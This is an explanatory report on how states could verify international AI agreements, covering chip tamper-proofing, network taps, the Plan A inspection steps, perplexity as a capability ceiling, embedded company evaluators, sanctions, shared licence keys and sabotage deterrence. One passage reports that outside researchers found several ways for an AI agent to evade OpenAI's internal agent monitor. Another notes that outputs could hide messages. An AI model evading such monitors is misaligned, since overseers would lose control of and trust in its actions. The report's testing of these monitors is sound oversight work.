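Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove or restrict what the chip does. Random testing could help catch devices that a state has altered. Inspectors who took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices would have a 63 percent chance of catching a state that had altered 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a state that had altered one. A secret training run needs many altered chips, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a single one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of a protected data centre.

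Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should have produced. Engineers could fit simple taps to existing data centres. Taps that copied all of the data would require changes to networking equipment that manufacturers build into or beside the chips.

Inspectors would use the sensor layer to audit declared computing jobs. For example, if a data centre's declared jobs should keep its chips busy 70 percent of the time, but its power use implies 95 percent, inspectors would ask about the unexplained quarter of its capacity. They would also re-run random pieces of the declared jobs on a cluster that both sides had secured, to see whether the results matched. Precise measurements might need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of sensors.

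The three layers that depend on people need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, its 2023 model, and any of them might have reported a breach. A government could use a smaller, carefully chosen team, and fewer people will be needed as AI takes over more engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest training the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating government could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it might report the government.

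Several weak layers of detection can together deter a breakout if they fail independently. In Gan's baseline, a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it. Six independent layers, each with a 7 percent chance of catching it, would together have a 35 percent chance. The combined chance would fall below 32 percent if the same small, loyal team could defeat several layers at once.

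### Tests and prototypes since 2025

Researchers have made most progress on checking declared work. An inspector can re-run a job to check it, but this is a good test only if honest runs give the same output. AI outputs often vary slightly from run to run, and a cheater could blame a mismatch on that noise or hide messages in it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that an inspector who knows a list of technical settings can reproduce the results of modern software for running models down to the last bit.

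*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a way to prove that a given model produced an output. It takes milliseconds, while earlier methods took minutes. The method assumes that the developer trained the model correctly, so the proofs cannot show how the developer trained it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all traffic into and out of a cluster. It does not cover hidden clusters. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, argues that engineers could in principle build a similar system from parts already on sale, without any chip that both sides trust. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure it was wired correctly.

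Hardware is further behind. Amodo, a British engineering firm, is prototyping the network taps and re-running equipment that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would need. According to *Fides*, an open-source software test version of such a tap, Amodo graded 17 pieces of this work and found that six had not started and seven were not on track. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo also asks for a team of outside attackers who would control the test plan and publish their negative findings. That would be a useful safeguard because the people who build these devices want them to work.

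IFP, an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, form a consortium with industry to build prototypes, shared test equipment and one fully verifiable data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimated that inspectors could check AI work in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The Amodo grades suggest that governments have barely begun that effort.

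### How Plan A's inspections would work

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported Plan A's release in July. The authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Its inspections would proceed roughly as follows, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan:

1. The United States and China tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed buyers, and both send inspectors to the factories.
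2. They locate the chips already in use. The biggest data centres are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest.
3. They move nearly all of these chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter.
4. Auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it.
5. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, until they pause in the mid-2030s.

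Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that data centres that train AI would have to be open about their work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that such openness could let researchers learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. But openness also spreads methods that a hidden project could use.

Step 1 is the easiest because fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge chips, by Scher and Thiergart's count. They would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, unless the sites that matter hold more than about 50,000 chips.

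Step 2 matters most, because auditors can't inspect chips that haven't been found. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a country hiding the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to turn them into a decisive advantage. The response window in Gan's model is much shorter because the cheater in that model restarts with all of its compute.

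Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. By that rough measure, a project with 1.5 percent of the compute would do its own research at about 12 percent of full speed, so a year's work would take about eight years. If the hidden share were 10 percent, the same work would take about three. The safety of Plan A therefore depends heavily on the size of the hidden share, which had to be estimated.

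Smuggling makes that number less certain, because sales records do not show where smuggled chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought compute equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If analysts cannot narrow that range, neither government could be sure it had found all but 1.5 percent. Finding the rest would require customs records, informers and spies.

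### Training runs, test results and military use

A development limit is the easiest promise to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that the equipment fills large buildings. Inspectors could also make some chips unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting 128 chips closely but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. But chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to it. If a model had a trillion numbers of one byte each, one full update would take more than a day to send at 10 megabytes a second.

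This advantage will shrink as developers learn to train models across many small sites with less communication, and as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can hold back any fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to monitor frontier AI while others prepare defences.

The difficulty with a testing agreement is what the tester gets to see. According to Scher and Thiergart, the tester must have the right model, neither side may steal from the other during the test, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. Confidential Computing could meet the first two requirements. A secure chip would run the tester's questions on the developer's model and release only a pass or fail result, and it could confirm that customers were using the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a small version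 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

Security does not help with the third requirement, because a weak test run on the right model still gives the wrong answer. Researchers are only beginning to learn how to measure many dangerous abilities. Two governments would learn more by running their own tests on each other's models than by exchanging reports, because reports can leave results out. But each government would have to allow the other's tests on its own models.

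A rival can inspect almost nothing about the military use of AI. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing from their scheme, and a model that selects targets may need very little computing power. Of the six layers, only whistleblowers and spies seem likely to discover that a commander had stopped reviewing a program's choices. Aarne and Petrie describe weapons that a state could prove it had trained to refuse offensive action, but call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report.

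### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have gone further than governments in letting inspectors in. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

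OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access of this kind has already produced findings that OpenAI's public statements would not have revealed. Two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6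 Astra.

Because METR works inside both companies, it could in theory, without passing on any secrets, tell each one whether the other was keeping a promise. Coe and Vaynman suggested a trusted third party of this kind for arms control. The companies would first have to make promises precise enough to check and give METR the job of checking them.

The limits on publication would then matter more. A rival mainly wants to know how capable an unreleased model is, which is also what a company most wants to redact. Publishing only whether the company had complied could avoid this problem. Delay is harder to solve, because a two-month wait would use up a third of a six-month response window. The companies also control the evaluators' access, so an evaluator that embarrasses its host too often could lose access unless the law guaranteed it.

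### Measuring progress by perplexity

A limit on capability, such as the ceiling in Plan A, needs a measure that both sides accept. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of one in five on average, its perplexity is 5. The average is geometric, so one very bad prediction counts heavily. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

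Perplexity has the advantage of improving fairly smoothly as developers use more data and compute, whereas a score on a fixed exam stops rising once models can answer nearly every question. It is also a single number, so publishing it reveals little about how a developer built the model.

Perplexity figures from different developers are hard to compare, however, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability, e^(−400), to a 1,000-character passage. The first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's into 200. The first model's perplexity is then e^(400/250), or 5.0, and the second's is e^(400/200), or 7.4. The first model's lower perplexity makes it look much better, although both predicted the passage equally well.

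Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this and gives both models 0.58 bits per character. Developers would also have to use the same text, since computer code is easier to predict than conversation. The text would have to be new, because a model predicts passages it saw in training much better than unfamiliar ones. An outside body could keep fresh passages secret and run the test itself.

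A common test would still miss abilities that a model gains after pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and may even worsen it. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and keep making its models more capable. Soviet and American seismologists at least agreed that they were trying to measure the size of an explosion, whereas two governments might agree on a model's perplexity and still dispute whether it measured the danger.

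### When the evidence is unclear

Inspectors will more often find something odd than something conclusive. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks at one site, require a cluster to stop temporarily, or impose a partial penalty. Having this range of responses would reduce the damage from false alarms.

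Inspectors also have to work out who is responsible. A company might break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer might do so in a rented data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations they should be able to see. A government that reports a violation promptly is probably not behind it, while one that stays silent may be. The rule works best where officials can see inside the data centres they are responsible for.

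### Resuming the race

The simplest response to a confirmed breach is for the injured side to resume development, which requires nobody's permission. Whether a government would do so depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be, as Gan's model showed.

Aarne and Petrie calculate when two states would keep an agreement. They assume that each state values winning the race at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that the first to break the agreement has at most a 75 percent chance of winning. They conclude that even a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both states in. If the existing balance is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0, breaking the agreement first is worth up to 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, before counting any harm from the catastrophe itself. That is slightly more than keeping the agreement is worth, so at those values the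 agreement holds only if each government regards a catastrophe as worse than losing.

A faster response would widen the margin. If the other side restarted quickly enough to cut the cheater's chance of winning to 60 percent, cheating would be worth only 0.81. Detecting a breach quickly and keeping staff and chips ready to resume therefore make cheating less attractive.

But the same readiness makes a collapse more dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* recounts an objection from researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the compute that Plan A holds back "dry tinder" because both countries could quickly redirect it to capability research if the deal broke down. The two governments could instead limit the number of chips, which would also be easier to enforce. Each country would then have less compute for restarting capability research or for cheating.

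### Cutting off chips and trade

Sanctions punish a breach without adding to the danger from AI. The injured side can also increase them in steps and lift them when the other side complies, as the law of countermeasures requires. The United States has an unusually strong sanction because it and its allies control most of the equipment for making advanced chips.

A cut-off works slowly because the cheater keeps the chips it already has and loses only further growth. If its compute would otherwise have doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a complete cut-off would leave it after a year with a quarter of the compute it would have had, and its research would run at half the speed. A breakout that took less than a year might succeed before the sanction had much effect.

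Washington has also weakened this threat by already restricting chip sales to China. A new cut-off would hurt China less than a country that could buy freely, and smuggling would reduce the harm further. Selling China more chips under an agreement would give Washington more to withdraw, but would also shorten the response window. China could withhold rare earths from the United States. Both governments have repeatedly imposed trade restrictions on each other, so these threats are credible. It is less clear whether either government would keep restrictions in place while its own companies lost sales.

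### Keys that either side could withhold

Aarne and Petrie discuss a faster sanction. Each AI chip would need an operating licence, a signed digital permission that must be renewed periodically. If every licence required signatures from both the American and the Chinese governments, either could halt the other's chips by refusing to sign. If licences lasted 30 days and their renewal dates were evenly spread, a refusal would shut down half of the chips within 15 days and all of them within 30. Plan A would eventually include a similar power.

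The veto would give the weaker side something to bargain with. A country that was falling behind could threaten to withhold its signature unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology, so it would have less reason to consider force. Aarne and Petrie do not expect either side to use the veto regularly.

A country that halted the other side's chips would probably have its own halted in return. By then hospitals, banks and factories might depend on those chips, so a government might hesitate to do so over anything less than a major breach. Aarne and Petrie suggest exempting small clusters and permanently approving some uses, such as running models that both sides consider safe. The threat would then apply mainly to training, and a government would be more likely to carry it out.

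They also describe a licence that any one of several major states could sign, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects every country from blackmail, for example during a quarrel over tariffs, but it makes the licence useless against a signatory that cheats, because that state would sign for its own chips. The same set of keys therefore cannot protect two governments from both blackmail and cheating.

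Shared keys also interfere with the threat to restart. If the injured side needs the cheater's signature to run its own chips, the cheater can stop it from resuming work. Aarne and Petrie describe a related problem with agreements that build the rules into the chips. If one country secretly found a way around the locks, the other might need a long time to unlock its own chips. They therefore think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, since either side could abandon it as soon as it caught the other cheating. A hidden cluster of chips without locks would cause the same problem as a way around the locks, because it could run without the other side's signature.

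None of this is possible yet. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. An on-chip lock strong enough to constrain a superpower would also be a target for any third country that wanted to switch off both sides' chips.

### The threat of sabotage

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert interference and cyberattacks and in the extreme by striking its data centres. They argued that this threat would deter states from trying.

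The argument is persuasive because data centres are large, fragile and dependent on outside power, and the major powers already have agencies for espionage and cyberattacks. A state could also sabotage a hidden site if it found one, whereas shared keys could not shut one down. A successful attack would slow the race, which a restart would not. Aarne and Petrie describe their mutual veto as a "less explosive" version of the same idea.

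A government would have to attack a nuclear power based on intelligence about how far an AI project had advanced. The United States spent six years disputing the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though its satellites could plainly see it. Evidence about an AI project would usually be weaker, and a mistaken strike could start a war. A government that believed its survival was at stake might strike anyway, so the threat is most credible when a mistake would do the most harm. The threat may also weaken with time, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect.

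Covert sabotage may also be ineffective as a deterrent, because a training run can fail for many reasons and a state that blames a technical fault will not learn that its rival has punished it. But if the saboteur reveals what it did, the other side may feel obliged to retaliate.

Sabotage threats could also discourage the openness that inspections need, because a country that declares its data centres shows its rivals where to attack. Baker and colleagues consider this risk manageable and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both countries had enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after losing those bases. A country with most of its AI chips in a few large buildings would have no such reserve, and might want to scatter or bury the chips before disclosing their locations.
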